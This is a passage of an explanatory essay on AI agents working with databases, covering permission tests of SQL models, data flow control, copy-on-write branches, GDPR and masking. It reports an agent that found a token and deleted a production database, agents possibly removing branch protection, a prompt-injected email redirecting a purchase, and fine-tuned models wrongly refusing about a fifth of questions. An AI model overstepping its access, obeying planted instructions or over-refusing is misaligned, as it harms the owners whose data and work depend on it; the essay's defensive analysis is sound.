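The Snowflake model is built for writing SQL, and without access limits it scored higher than GPT-5 on Spider. Skill at writing queries evidently doesn't make a model stay within its permissions. In one case, the Snowflake model identified that a request required an update, then wrote a SELECT instead of refusing. Violations also became more common as questions required joining more tables. Newer models available in December 2026 may do better.

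Hiding the forbidden columns from the model did not reliably prevent violations. On BIRD, it reduced violations for several models but raised GPT-5-mini's rate from 12.7% to 26.8%. GPT-5-mini guessed the names of real hidden columns about twice as often as before, but most of its violations were queries that used only permitted columns to answer a question it should have refused. Such queries don't expose forbidden data, but they can give the user a wrong answer.

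Training a model to refuse also had a drawback. Fei and Yang fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter SQL model on examples with roles. Its violations on Spider fell from about 50% to 6%, but it then wrongly refused about a fifth of all the questions.

*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested having a second model check each query against the permissions. On the paper's version of BIRD, GPT-4o-mini caught 76% of forbidden requests alone and 95% with the separate check. More than a fifth of the refusals were still mistakes, and all the systems became less reliable as the policies grew longer. The models tested were small and are now old.

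Fei and Yang do not propose that models replace database permissions, which turn such a violation into an error message.

### Limits on how data may be used

Permissions control which data an agent can read, but not what it may do with the data afterwards. *Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) proposes rules about how data may be combined and where the results may go. A hospital might let a doctor read two sets of records but forbid joining them unless the patient has consented. A company might let an agent read untrusted text but keep that text out of any result that goes into a prompt.

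Ang and colleagues, also at Columbia, illustrate the idea with an agent that prepares tax returns. It reads credit card receipts and adds deductible costs to a table of expenses. At most half the cost of a meal may be deducted, so the rule is:

```
SOURCE Receipts SINK Expenses
CONSTRAINT Expenses.biz_use <= 0.5 OR Receipts.category != 'Meal'
```

SOURCE names the table the data comes from and SINK the table it goes to. Before a new row enters Expenses, the system checks the receipt behind it. If the receipt is for a meal and the agent has marked more than half as a business cost, the row violates the rule and the system can leave it out. An ordinary permission couldn't express this rule, because the agent is allowed both to read receipts and to add expenses.

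The same language can protect privacy. In the shop, this rule would remove any result based on the orders of fewer than ten customers:

```
SOURCE orders
CONSTRAINT COUNT(distinct orders.customer_id) >= 10
ON FAIL REMOVE
```

Unlike the refund_totals view, the rule would apply to queries that nobody had planned for.

To enforce such rules, the system must determine which input rows contributed to each result. Recording this in full can make a query thousands of times slower. Summers avoids this slowdown by rewriting each query so that the database checks the rule while it computes the answer. On a standard set of business queries, the overhead averaged about zero on five database engines, including PostgreSQL and SQL Server. In the detailed tests on one engine, only one query slowed down noticeably.

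Language models did badly at the same kind of check. Ang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 a simple rule, such as an average quantity below 30, along with a query and its first 100 results. The models scored only 0.4 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that were real violations with the share of real violations that were flagged.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, since 100 results may not reveal an average taken over a much larger table. In another of Summers's tests, GPT-5.2 correctly judged all 1,000 updates against a short list of permitted status changes, though it was about a hundred times slower than the database check. A model may therefore judge adequately when it can see everything relevant to the rule, but a team can't assume that it will.

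Data flow control does not yet solve the differencing problem, because it checks one query at a time and both of the shop's totals would pass. An earlier system, DataLawyer, supports rules that refer to other queries, but Summers reports that it more than doubles the running time of every query. Data flow control also doesn't cover queries that look for something missing, such as customers with no orders. Once the agent has moved results into a Python script or a file, the database can no longer trace them.

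### Correcting an agent after a blocked step

Summers and colleagues extended the method from database queries to all of an agent's tool calls. Their system records prompts, tool inputs and tool outputs as tables, so a rule can depend on where a value came from. In one task, a user asks an agent to buy the same shirt again, but an email the agent reads contains an instruction to buy a different product. The purchase looks normal, but the product number came from the email, not from the user's past orders. The system blocks the purchase, reports the broken rule to the agent and directs it to the order history.

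They tested this on four collections of safety tasks with five open-weight models. On average, attacks or other unsafe outcomes fell from 30–74% of runs, depending on the collection, to 0.2–14%. Task success rose by as much as 12.7 percentage points.

The system was compared with nine other defences on AgentDyn, one of the collections, all using the model Qwen3 235B. It completed 61% of tasks, and no attack succeeded. Some of the other defences, such as CaMeL, stopped most attacks but completed few tasks, and the rest completed many tasks but let many attacks through.

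The explanation given with each refusal affected task success. Compared with no defence, task success fell by 36.2 points when the system ended a run at the first violation, and by 10.5 points when it gave a generic message about breaking a security policy. It rose by 6.5 points with the specific message. All three versions stopped nearly all the attacks, so the explanation mainly helped the agent return to its proper task.

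These results probably overstate how well the method works, because Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the rules for each task from the user's request and the available tools, and the researchers checked them by hand. A company would need rules that worked for requests it hadn't seen. For one model, the rules were so strict that they blocked some safe actions. In AgentDyn, a single document could contain both an attack and information the agent needed, so no rule about the source could separate them. The system then asked a language model whether the text contained instructions, and that part of the check can be wrong in the same way as Supabase's earlier filters.

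## Database branches and what they isolate

Permissions can stop an agent from damaging production, but they also stop it from trying out a repair. Testing a corrected refund calculation or a new column requires a database that resembles the real one, and a branch can serve this purpose.

### How copy-on-write works

PostgreSQL stores tables in 8 KB pages and records every change in a log. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) explains that Neon builds its branches on that log.

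1. Neon marks the 10:00 position in production's log. It copies no data, so the branch is only a pointer to a moment in its parent's history.
2. When the agent reads a page on the branch, the storage system supplies the page as it stood at 10:00.
3. At 10:02 the agent corrects the refund on order 17. The storage system saves the change for the branch alone, which now has its own version of that page.
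4. At 10:05 a customer places order 901. This change comes after the marked position, so the branch doesn't contain it.
5. When the developer deletes the branch, its own changes go with it and production's pages stay as they were.

A 100 GB database has about 13.1 million pages. If the agent changes something on 0.5% of them, the branch needs 65,536 new pages, or 0.5 GB. A full copy would need another 100 GB.

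The storage a branch needs depends on how many pages the agent changes. If an order takes up 100 bytes, about 80 orders fit on a page. Ignoring indexes, correcting 65,536 neighbouring orders changes about 820 pages, or 6.4 MB, while correcting the same number scattered one to a page changes all 65,536 pages. Databricks' *Branches*, the documentation for a PostgreSQL service called Lakebase, gives a similar estimate of about 1 GB of storage for 1 GB of changes to a 100 GB database. Databricks charges for only the changes if a branch has an expiry date, but bills a permanent branch for its full size.

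Branches share pages with production, so the provider can't delete old production history while a branch still depends on it. A forgotten branch therefore uses up storage even if nobody writes to it.

### Other kinds of copy

| Copy | Data in it | Can the agent write to it? | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch | the parent's, from one moment | yes | shared with the parent, plus changes |
| Backup | production's, from one moment | not until somebody restores it | separate, if the team keeps it elsewhere |
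| Replica | production's, continuously updated | no | usually a full second copy |
| Full clone | production's, from one moment | yes | a full second copy |
| Schema-only copy | none | yes | almost none |

A branch can help with small accidents. If somebody drops a table at 10:23, a branch of the database as it was at 10:22 still contains the table, if the host has kept that history. A branch can't replace a backup, though, because a fault in the shared storage could destroy both the branch and its parent.

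Vendors don't all mean the same thing by "branch". Supabase's *Branching* describes a branch that copies the project's settings, rebuilds its tables from migrations and starts without data unless the customer asks for it. Neon copies all the data by default but also offers schema-only branches.

### How agents use branches

*Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents on Neon created 20 times more branches than humans and performed 50 times more rollbacks. The paper gives no counts and doesn't specify whether the comparison is per user or in total. If both figures have the same basis, agents rolled back about two and a half times as often per branch as humans did, which would fit with agents trying several approaches and discarding most of them.

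BranchBench, published in April 2026, tested whether databases can keep up with this. In each step, a worker creates a branch, changes it, runs queries to judge the result and sometimes deletes the branch. Each of the five workloads had a two-hour limit. The table shows the results for Neon and for Dolt, a database built around version control like Git's, the tool programmers use to track changes to code.

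| Workload | What the agents do | Steps | Neon finished | Dolt finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | build and test features in parallel | 100 | 25 | all |
| Failure reproduction | replay old transactions to find the one that caused a fault | 10 | all | all |
| Data cleaning | try different repairs and compare them | 200 | 26 | all |
| Tree search | explore a plan one decision at a time | 1,000 | 33 | 170 |
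| Simulation | play out many random futures | 1,000 | 348 | unknown |

No system finished all five. Neon runs a separate server for each branch, which keeps queries fast, but its cloud service allowed only 20 live branches at once. Neon was also 25 times slower than Dolt at creating a branch and 1,500 times slower at switching to one. Dolt runs every branch on one server and stores data in a tree that grows with each branch and change, so its reads were up to 4,000 times slower than Neon's.

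The researchers also tested Xata and TigerData, which took far longer to create branches, and two methods built into PostgreSQL. One copies the database's files, and the other uses savepoints inside a transaction. Both methods completed only failure reproduction and simulation, in which the agent discards each branch as soon as it has judged the result. Savepoints can't hold several alternatives side by side, because rolling back to a savepoint discards the work done after it.

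The workloads reflect what the researchers expect agents to do, so the results don't show that branching fails for ordinary work. The shop's developer needs only one branch to fix the refund bug. But the software development workload hit Neon's branch limit and stopped with only five workers, because they kept most of their branches. Even a small team therefore has to delete old branches.

### The argument that branches prevent damage

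Netlify, a web hosting company, gives every agent run a branch copied from the production database. It promises in its documentation that there is "no risk of an agent corrupting production data" and concludes that agents can safely ship work from start to finish. Neon (2026) also recommends a branch for each run so that agents can "try risky changes safely".

The claim that an agent on a branch can do no damage rests on four premises:

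- Writes on the branch never reach the parent.
- The agent holds only the branch's credentials.
- Nothing in the branch acts on the outside world.
- Somebody checks the changes before they go back into production.

Even if all four hold, the argument covers damage but not disclosure. A branch with the shop's full data contains every customer's name and address, and an agent can leak them from there as easily as from production.

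### Whether writes reach the parent

The premise that changes to a branch don't affect production is the best supported, because it follows from how copy-on-write storage works. If the agent sets every refund on the branch to zero, production still has the right amounts, and the developer can reset the branch.

A branch can still harm its parent without writing to it. A PostgreSQL database can subscribe to a stream of changes from another database, and the shop's database might receive orders this way from a separate wholesale system. An earlier version of Neon's replication page warned that a new branch inherited its parent's subscription. If the parent's server was suspended at the time, the branch could take over the stream and the parent would miss updates. For the shop, that would have meant lost orders, even if the agent had made no mistake. Neon has since fixed this by removing such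 subscriptions from a branch before its server starts.

Making the copy can also interrupt the service. PostgreSQL 18 has a fast cloning method that relies on copy-on-write in the file system, but nobody can be connected to the source database while it runs, so using it on the live database would take the shop offline. Creating a branch on Neon or Databricks puts no load on production.

A branch may still compete with the production database for the same machine's resources. In BranchBench, Dolt's total read speed stopped rising at four active branches, so an agent running heavy queries on a branch could slow down a shop whose production data is on the same server.

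### Credentials that work beyond the branch

PocketOS's agent was working in staging when it found a token and used it to delete the production database. The token would have worked just as well if the agent had been working on a branch. A branch limits what an agent can do through one database connection, but the agent can still use any other credential it can access.

The branch's own password may also work on production. According to Neon's *Protected branches*, a new branch includes its parent's roles, with the same passwords by default. The branch has a different address, so an agent using the connection string it received will reach the branch. But if the agent finds production's address, perhaps in an old settings file, it can log in there with the same password.

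Customers can prevent this by marking the production branch as protected. Neon then generates new passwords for every branch created from it. Only paid plans offer protection, for two or five branches per project depending on the plan. Databricks' *Protected branches* describes the same default, with one protected branch per project. Supabase gives each branch its own credentials without requiring such a setting.

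Protection on Neon also prevents anyone from deleting the production branch or its project. But somebody with access to Neon's API can remove the protection with a single request. The protection would stop an agent that had confused two branches, but not one that tried to get around the refusal. An agent that creates its own branches may well hold an API key that can remove the protection, so it is safer to have a script that the agent can't access create the branch and give the agent only the connection string.

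The application also needs the right credential. Prisma's *Environments* warns that if an app reads its database address from the DATABASE_URL setting, a preview's separation from production depends on the value of that setting. If the preview still has production's address, the agent can test its changes on live data instead of the branch.

### Effects outside the database

A branch copies whatever is in the parent, including records that cause other systems to act.

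| What the shop's branch might contain | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| a queue of unsent emails | real customers receive each message twice |
| a scheduled job | the job runs on both databases and orders the same stock twice |
| a webhook (a rule that calls an outside service when a row changes) | the warehouse ships a test order |
| the payment provider's key | a test refund pays out real money |

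Most of these effects need an application as well as the data, because data alone can't send an email. But an agent testing its refund fix will probably start a copy of the shop's software and connect it to the branch. Resetting the branch afterwards doesn't recall any emails or money the software has sent.

In the forum post *Preventing production data from scheduling application workflows on preview branch*, Neon user helpful-purple described an application that read its customers' schedules from the database, so a preview running on a branch would start workflows for real customers. A missing credential would have made those workflows fail. The user considered deleting the schedules after creating each branch, but realized that a colleague who created a branch by hand might forget to do so.

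Scheduled jobs can also be stored in the database itself. Neon's *The pg_cron extension* explains how to set up a job that moves old orders to an archive every Sunday. A copy of that job would be harmless on a branch because it changes only the branch's tables, but a job that called an outside service could do harm outside the branch.

Providers differ in what they switch off on a branch. Supabase replaces a branch's email passwords and login secrets with placeholders, which prevents some accidents, but it turns on the webhook feature for every branch. InsForge, another platform for building apps, copies email settings and scheduled jobs to the branch. It also shares the secret that signs users' login tokens, so a customer logged in to the live app is also logged in on the branch.

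The most thorough list of what to disable in a test copy is in *Neutralized database*, from the business software company Odoo. Every test copy of a customer's database starts with scheduled actions, outgoing email, bank synchronisation, payment providers and delivery methods disabled, and a red banner marks the copy so that nobody mistakes it for the live system. Odoo can do this because it wrote the application and knows which settings have effects outside the database. A general database host can't tell which of a customer's tables is an email queue, so the customer has to write its own list.

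### Files, processes and caches

Resetting a database branch doesn't undo the changes an agent has made outside the database. Suppose the shop's agent renames a column on the branch, changes the code to match and starts the app, which loads the list of columns into memory. If the agent then resets the branch, the column gets its old name back, but the code and the running app still use the new name. The next test fails for a reason unrelated to refunds, and the agent may try to fix something that wasn't broken.

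*Agentic Data Environments*, by Ang and colleagues, also describes the opposite mistake, in which a system copies the agent's running program but both copies use the same database. Changes from one attempt then show up in the other. The paper concludes that a branch has to capture everything the session depends on, from open files to cached data. Its prototype, Checkpoint-lite, saved a file system's state in 66 milliseconds regardless of size, whereas saving 2 GB with containers took 11.2 seconds.

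Other researchers have built parts of the same solution. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) isolates files and processes so that an agent can keep or discard both at once. *DeltaBox* (2026) restores the agent's sandbox quickly but undoes nothing outside it, so a database write remains unless the database also supports undoing it. *Planarian* (2026) provides hooks that can link a database branch to a checkpoint of the agent's files and processes, so that all three return to the same moment.

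### Merging changes back

Discarding a branch is easy because nothing on it needs to be kept. Merging is harder because production has continued to change since the branch was created. If the shop replaced its orders table with the branch's version, it would lose order 901 and every other order placed since 10:00.

Many providers avoid this problem by not merging rows. Databricks can reset a branch to match its parent, but not the reverse, so developers use migrations to apply schema changes to the parent, and the changed rows stay in the branch. Databricks' *Manage branches* describes a screen that shows schema differences before merging.

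Branching protects production only until the changes are deployed. When somebody merges a Supabase branch, Supabase automatically applies the branch's migrations to production and deploys its functions. If the migrations fail, Supabase skips the steps that depend on them. This catches a migration that crashes, but not one that runs successfully but drops the wrong column. Netlify also applies migrations automatically on every production deployment, so its assurance that agents can safely ship their work goes too far.

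A migration that worked on the branch may still fail in production, where rows added since the branch was created might break its assumptions. A migration that locks the orders table for 30 seconds delays nobody on a branch, but on the live database it stops customers from checking out.

Some databases can merge the rows themselves. Among the production systems in BranchBench, only Dolt fully supported both comparing and merging branches. In *Git4Data*, Gou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added both to MatrixOne, a database made by the company that employs most of them. Their diff command lists the rows that differ between two versions. Their merge command compares each row as it was at the moment of branching, as it is now in production and as it is on the branch.

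| Order | Refund at 10:00 | Production now | Branch now | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | $80 | $80 | $30 | $30 |
| 18 | $60 | $20 | $60 | $20 |
| 19 | $90 | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| 20 | $70 | $25 | $35 | conflict |

A staff member and the agent have both corrected the refund on order 20, but to different amounts. The person merging can choose in advance to abort the whole merge, keep production's version or take the branch's version. Keeping production's version leaves the agent's repair incomplete, while taking the branch's version overwrites the staff member's correction. Git4Data compares whole rows, so it would report a conflict even if the staff member had changed only the order's status.

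A merge can also go wrong without a conflict. Suppose the agent deletes a duplicate customer record that has no orders from its branch, and the customer places an order under that record in production before the merge. The two changes affect different rows, and each is valid by itself, but together they leave an order without a customer record. Gou and colleagues list this kind of problem as unsolved, along with merging branches whose schemas have changed.

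Speed is less of an obstacle. With a 100 GB table, Git4Data created a branch in 0.2 seconds. It compared 1,000 changed rows in 0.19 seconds and merged them in 0.35 seconds, while ordinary SQL took more than five minutes for each task. On four of BranchBench's workloads, Git4Data ran 8 to 18 times faster than Dolt. Its developers took these measurements on a prototype, but even a much slower merge would be usable for a few refunds.

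For a repair that small, the shop doesn't need a database that can merge. The agent can work out the corrections on a branch and write each one so that it applies only if production still has the old value:

```sql
UPDATE orders SET refunded_cents = 3000
WHERE id = 17 AND refunded_cents = 8000;
```

If a staff member has changed the refund since 10:00, the statement changes nothing, and the developer can look at that order by hand.

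## Branches as copies of personal data

Neon says that creating a branch "copies no data", but it also describes the standard branch as a copy of its parent's latest data. Both statements are true, because the first is about storage and the second is about what someone who logs in can read. This leaves open whether a branch that duplicates no bytes is a copy of the customers' personal data.

For disclosure, a branch counts as a copy of the data as soon as it accepts connections, because anyone with its address and a working password can read customer 7's name and home address there. This is true even though all the shop's branches share one set of pages on the provider's disks. The risk of disclosure depends on how many places people can read the records from, who can read them there, and for how long.

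A branch can hold the last copy of a deleted record. The provider has to keep any old page that a branch still uses, so customer 7's record can remain in a branch after the shop deletes it from production, even if the branch added no bytes when the agent created it.

### Forty branches a day

Suppose the shop's agents create 40 branches of production a day and each branch lasts a week, so that 280 branches exist at any moment, all with the full customers table. Customer 7 asks the shop to delete their data, and a developer removes it from production within the hour. The record is still readable on the 280 branches until they expire, and the last of them expires a week later.

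If agents create *r* branches a day and each lasts *T* days, *rT* branches exist at once. After a deletion in production, the number that still hold the record falls steadily to zero over *T* days. Counting one branch readable for one day as a branch-day, the remaining exposure is

*rT*² / 2 branch-days

| Lifetime of each branch | Branches at any moment | Branch-days after the deletion |
|---|---|---|
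| 1 hour | 1.7 | 0.03 (50 minutes) |
| 1 day | 40 | 20 |
| 7 days | 280 | 980 |
| 30 days | 1,200 | 18,000 |

Halving the number of branches halves the remaining exposure, but halving their lifetime cuts it to a quarter. Branch-days are a crude measure, since a branch that only one agent can open counts the same as one the whole company can open. They are still useful because each extra day is another chance for a password to leak or an agent to follow a planted instruction.

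The developer could repeat the deletion on all 280 branches. Resetting them to match production would also remove the record, but would destroy the agents' unfinished work. Or the shop could wait for the branches to expire. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires a company to erase the data without undue delay and to tell the customer within a month what it has done. The shop might be able to defend a week's delay, but not leaving the data on a branch that never expires.

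Deleted records can also reappear in a new branch if someone creates it from an earlier point in time. In July 2025, Neon kept one day of history by default and up to 30 days on its largest plan. With 30 days of history and branches that last a week, customer 7 could still be readable 37 days after the deletion. PlanetScale's *Data Branching* describes filling a new branch from the latest backup, so a customer deleted since that backup would reappear.

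A shared development branch can bring back a deleted record indefinitely. Databricks suggests making every developer's branch a child of one long-lived development branch. That branch can't have an expiry date, because Databricks doesn't allow one on a branch with children. If nobody resets it after customer 7's deletion, every new branch made from it will contain the record.

### Who can read a branch

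A branch normally starts with its parent's permissions. According to SingleStore's *Database Branching*, a branch in its database inherits them automatically. On Databricks, later permission changes on one branch don't affect the others. If the shop revokes an agent role's right to read the customers table in production, the role keeps that right on every existing branch.

Inherited permissions can help if they are narrow, since refund_reader can read only orders on a branch too. But an agent often works on a branch because it needs to change the schema, which in PostgreSQL requires ownership. The easy solution is to connect the agent as the role that owns everything, which can also read everything. Moving an agent from a restricted role in production to the owner's role on a branch reduces the risk of damage but increases the risk of disclosure.

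A setup script can avoid this by giving the agent ownership of only the table it needs to change:

```sql
-- Run on the branch, not in production
GRANT USAGE, CREATE ON SCHEMA public TO refund_agent;
ALTER TABLE orders OWNER TO refund_agent;
```

The agent can now add a column to orders, but it still gets an error if it tries to read customers.

Network controls can also be weaker on branches. Neon can restrict connections to listed addresses, and has an option to apply the list to protected branches only. With that option on, the protected production branch accepts connections only from the shop's office, while unprotected branches with the same customer data accept them from anywhere. Supabase copies the parent's network restrictions to each branch.

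Preview sites can also expose the personal data in a branch. A preview is a temporary copy of a website that a team uses to check a change before releasing it. Netlify automatically connects every preview to its own branch of the production database. The preview logs in to the database by itself, so visitors don't need the password, and it may run code that nobody has reviewed. If the agent's new refund page has a bug that shows customers each other's orders, anyone who can open the preview may see real orders.

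### Forgotten branches

Branches created in Neon's web console are deleted after one day by default. Branches created through the API or the command line have no expiry date unless the caller sets one. Scripts and agents use those two routes, so the branches people are least likely to notice last indefinitely by default. Neon acknowledges that developers forget preview environments and that agents start creating thousands of branches.

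Closing the work a branch was created for doesn't always delete the branch. According to Neon's *Managing Vercel preview branch cleanup*, one of Neon's two integrations with Vercel, a web hosting company, deletes a branch only after Vercel has deleted every preview that uses it. Vercel keeps previews for 180 days by default, so a branch can outlast its purpose by about six months. Vercel also keeps a minimum number of the most recent previews, typically ten, however old they are. The other integration deletes branches sooner, but it checks for unneeded ones only when somebody creates a new preview, so a project with no new previews keeps its old branches.

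Neon may archive a branch that nobody uses. According to Neon's *Branch archiving*, this moves the data to cheaper storage, and Neon restores it when somebody next connects. Customers' records in an archived branch therefore remain readable.

It is unclear how common forgotten branches are. In one anecdote on Answer Overflow, a site that republishes forum threads, a Neon user reported reaching a limit of 500 branches, some about a year old. Neon recommends an automated job that deletes the branch as soon as the developer closes the proposed change.

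### What vendors copy by default

| Provider | Data in a new branch | How long the branch lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Neon | everything | one day from the web console, no limit from the API or command line |
| Databricks | everything | up to 30 days or forever, as the creator chooses |
| SingleStore | everything | until somebody drops it |
| Netlify | everything | tied to a preview |
| Supabase | none | until the proposed change closes; persistent branches stay |
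| PlanetScale (MySQL) | none | until somebody deletes it |

Supabase says its branches start empty to protect sensitive production data. PlanetScale copies data to a branch only if the customer turns on data branching for the database and then selects it for that branch. It copies every table, and the customer can't exclude any.

The technology partly explains the difference. Neon uses copy-on-write, which makes a full branch as quick to create as an empty one, and it promotes full branches as a way to avoid setting up test data. PlanetScale restores a backup instead and charges for a branch of production as if it were a second production database, which gives the customer a reason to delete the branch.

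Neon's branches without data were still in beta in November 2026. According to Neon's *Schema-only branches*, restoring such a branch from another one copies in the data as well as the schema, which could surprise a team. Neon can also mask a branch's data.

Protecting the production branch on Neon or Databricks changes the passwords on new branches, but not the records they contain.

### Figures on breaches outside production

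In *What is database branching?*, an article for the database vendor Xata, Thompson states that 60% of organisations had data breaches or theft outside production in 2025, up 11% from the year before.

The 60% figure comes from Perforce's *The 2025 State of Data Compliance and Security Report* (2025), a survey of 280 leaders at large companies. Perforce sells software for masking and copying test data. It asked whether the organisation had experienced breaches or theft involving sensitive data outside production, without setting a time limit, so the figure doesn't describe 2025 alone. Perforce's own introduction also wrongly presents it as a figure for 2025. The 11% is a relative increase from the 54% reported in Perforce (2024), a rise of six percentage points.

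Perforce's *High Confidence, Persistent Risk* (2026), the next survey, makes the 60% figure harder to believe. It asked more than 500 leaders and found that 34% had experienced such breaches. The share of companies that have ever had a breach can't fall from one year to the next if the same companies answer, so the two groups must have differed or understood the question differently.

The surveys also don't separate branches from other copies. In 2025, 54% of the companies kept one or two copies of each production dataset, and fewer than 1% kept more than ten. The shop, with 280 branches, would be far above ten.

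### Digi's test database

In the leading European case on test copies, the Hungarian internet and television provider Digi created a test database after a server failure in April 2018 and copied into it the personal data of about a third of its private customers. Digi fixed the fault but did not delete the test database. In September 2019, an "ethical hacker" told Digi that he had accessed data on around 322,000 people, and sent a line from the test database as proof.

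Digi deleted the database and reported the breach. The Hungarian data protection authority fined it 100 million forints, about €248,000. The authority blamed the breach directly on Digi's failure to delete the database sooner, according to Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*.

Digi challenged the fine, and a Budapest court asked the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) to interpret the GDPR. The ruling, *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), deals with two principles.

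Purpose limitation means that a company may process personal data only in ways compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data. The CJEU held that storing customers' data in a newly created database is "further processing", so the company has to consider whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one. Testing and correcting errors can be compatible with Digi's original purpose of providing subscriptions, because errors in the subscriber database could disrupt that service and customers could expect a company to fix them. The Court left the final assessment to the Hungarian judges, who also had to consider the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for customers and the safeguards.

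Storage limitation means a company may keep data that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires. The Court held that Digi could not keep the test database longer than it needed for the tests and corrections. Digi argued that its failure to delete the data was an oversight, but the Court found this irrelevant.

The case didn't involve copy-on-write storage, and a company might argue that a branch stores nothing new. That argument would probably fail, because the GDPR's definition of processing includes consulting data, using it and making it available. An agent can do all of these on a branch without copying any data.

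For the shop, a branch for repairing refunds closely resembles Digi's permitted purpose. Having an agent use a branch to find customers likely to buy a new product is less closely linked to their orders, so the shop would need to justify it separately. If the refund repair takes an hour and the branch lasts a week, the shop keeps the data for more than six days without a purpose. The shop must also be able to show that it kept the data only as long as necessary, so forgetting to delete the branch is not a defence.

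### Standards for test environments

Card payments have the strictest rule. The current text of PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, is reproduced in WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.5*. It bans live card numbers from pre-production environments unless those environments belong to the protected zone for card data and meet all the standard's requirements. Cloudaware's *6.5.5 Live PANs are not used in pre-production environments* also lists an older version, which banned live card numbers from testing and development without that exception. A shop that stored card numbers in its orders table would have to bring all 280 branches up to the full standard.

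PCI DSS also requires companies to separate these environments from production and to enforce the separation with access controls, as WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.3* shows. A branch that accepts production's passwords is hard to reconcile with that requirement.

The broader standards allow live data under conditions. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue that US federal agencies use, includes a control on live data, quoted in myctrl.tools' *SA-3(2) Use Of Live Or Operational Data*. An organisation should approve, document and control the use of live data in preproduction environments, and should protect those environments at the same level as the data. An organisation that limits access to production to a list of permitted addresses, but has no such list for its branches, would fail the second requirement.

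ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, is less specific. Its 2022 edition requires organisations to select, protect and manage test information appropriately (control 8.33) and to separate development, test and production environments (control 8.31), but neither control bans testing with live data.

The minimum-necessary rule in HIPAA, the US health privacy law, applies to test databases, although the law has no special rule for them. Apart from exceptions such as treatment, health providers and insurers must make reasonable efforts to use only the health information a purpose requires. A clinic that gave an agent every patient's record to fix an appointment form would struggle to show that the agent needed them all.

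### Branches compared with old staging copies

Defenders of branches can reply that the usual alternative is worse. Thompson describes teams that copy production into a shared staging database every night and mask it with a script that falls behind whenever the schema changes. Digi's test database existed for about 17 months. A branch that only one agent can open, and only for an hour, may well expose customers' data less than either database.

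The arithmetic supports this reply when branches are very short-lived. With one-hour branches, the shop has fewer than two copies on average, hardly more than a single staging database. A deleted customer's data disappears from all of them within an hour, and each copy has one reader instead of a whole department. With one-week branches, the shop has 280 copies, and one leaked password may open all of them if they share production's passwords.

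The reply also assumes that the branches replace the staging copy. A team that keeps both increases its exposure. A branch can also be safer than an old staging copy and still expose more data than restricted access to production. Even a one-hour branch of the whole database lets the agent read every customer's address, which the refund_reader role in production never does.

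## Masked, pseudonymised and anonymous copies

A team that doesn't want its agent to see customers' addresses can mask the data before giving the agent a branch. Neon has offered masked branches since November 2025, and in its launch post it describes one as a branch that "behaves completely like production but holds no sensitive information". In practice these two properties conflict, because many of the details that make a copy behave like production also help to identify customers, so the whole copy may not be safe for an agent to read.

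### One customer in four versions

Suppose the shop also stores each customer's postcode and date of birth. Here are six customers with their latest orders:

| id | name | postcode | born | latest order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ana Ruiz | 47012 | 1989-12-29 | desk lamp |
| 4 | Ben Cole | 47168 | 1984-03-02 | kettle |
| 5 | Cara Lind | 47511 | 1981-07-14 | backpack |
| 6 | Dev Shah | 42020 | 1972-07-14 | insulin pen case |
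| 7 | Eva Novak | 42678 | 1971-05-22 | insulin pen case |
| 8 | Finn Moss | 42630 | 1979-03-22 | insulin pen case |

Masking replaces sensitive values with altered ones, and the result may or may not protect anyone. Pseudonymised data is personal data that can be linked back to a person only with separately held information. Data is anonymous if nobody can be identified from it by means reasonably likely to be used. Synthetic data consists of invented records, usually generated to resemble real ones.

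| Version of customer 7 | id | name | postcode | born | latest order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 7 | Mary Holt | 42678 | 1971-05-22 | insulin pen case |
| Pseudonymised | c41f | Mary Holt | 42xxx | 1971 | insulin pen case |
| Anonymous | no row, only totals for large groups | | | | |
| Synthetic | 5003 | Lena Marsh | 43150 | 1976-02-11 | garden hose |

The masked row has a false name, but anyone who can read production can look up id 7, and a neighbour who knows Eva's birthday and postcode can recognise her row without access to production. In a shop with thousands of customers, someone should need the list that links c41f to customer 7 to identify the pseudonymised row, so the shop has to keep that list away from the agent. Synthetic data isn't automatically anonymous either, because a generator fitted to the real table can reproduce an unusual record almost exactly.

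### Masking techniques

| Technique | In the shop | What it preserves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | each name becomes a random invented one | the format | the same person gets different names in different tables |
| Consistent replacement | one email address always becomes the same code | joins between tables | someone with the method and its secret can undo it |
| Generalisation | a birth date becomes a decade | true but coarser statistics | exact values are gone |
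| Shuffling | values in a column move to other rows | the column's overall distribution | links between records become false |
| Noise | an $80 refund becomes $72 to $88 | approximate totals | exact comparisons fail |
| Generated data | new rows imitate the old ones | the patterns the generator learned | odd records may be missing |

PostgreSQL Anonymizer, an open-source extension developed by the company Dalibo, offers most of these. A developer attaches a rule to each sensitive column:

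```sql
SECURITY LABEL FOR anon ON COLUMN customers.name
  IS 'MASKED WITH FUNCTION anon.dummy_name()';
SECURITY LABEL FOR anon ON COLUMN customers.email
  IS 'MASKED WITH FUNCTION anon.hash(email)';
```

The second rule uses a hash, a code computed from the original value. The same address always gives the same code, so tables can still be joined on email address. PostgreSQL Anonymizer's *Various Masking Strategies* explains that the hash includes a salt, secret text meant to stop people from recomputing the hash. The salt is empty by default, and if it stays empty, an agent with a shell and a list of email addresses could hash each address and look for matches.

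Shuffling data to protect it can also make it useless. In PostgreSQL Anonymizer's *1- Static Masking*, a tutorial about a fictional boutique, the owner masks the customers' surnames and phone numbers, but a query on the payments table still finds the best customer's row. Shuffling the customer numbers in that table breaks the link between customers and their payments, but it also assigns payments to the wrong people, so an agent asked for revenue per customer would get wrong figures.

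### Stored values and query results

Static masking overwrites the stored values in a copy. Dynamic masking leaves the stored values unchanged and alters them only in the results of queries run by a masked role, so the agent always gets current data and needs no separate copy.

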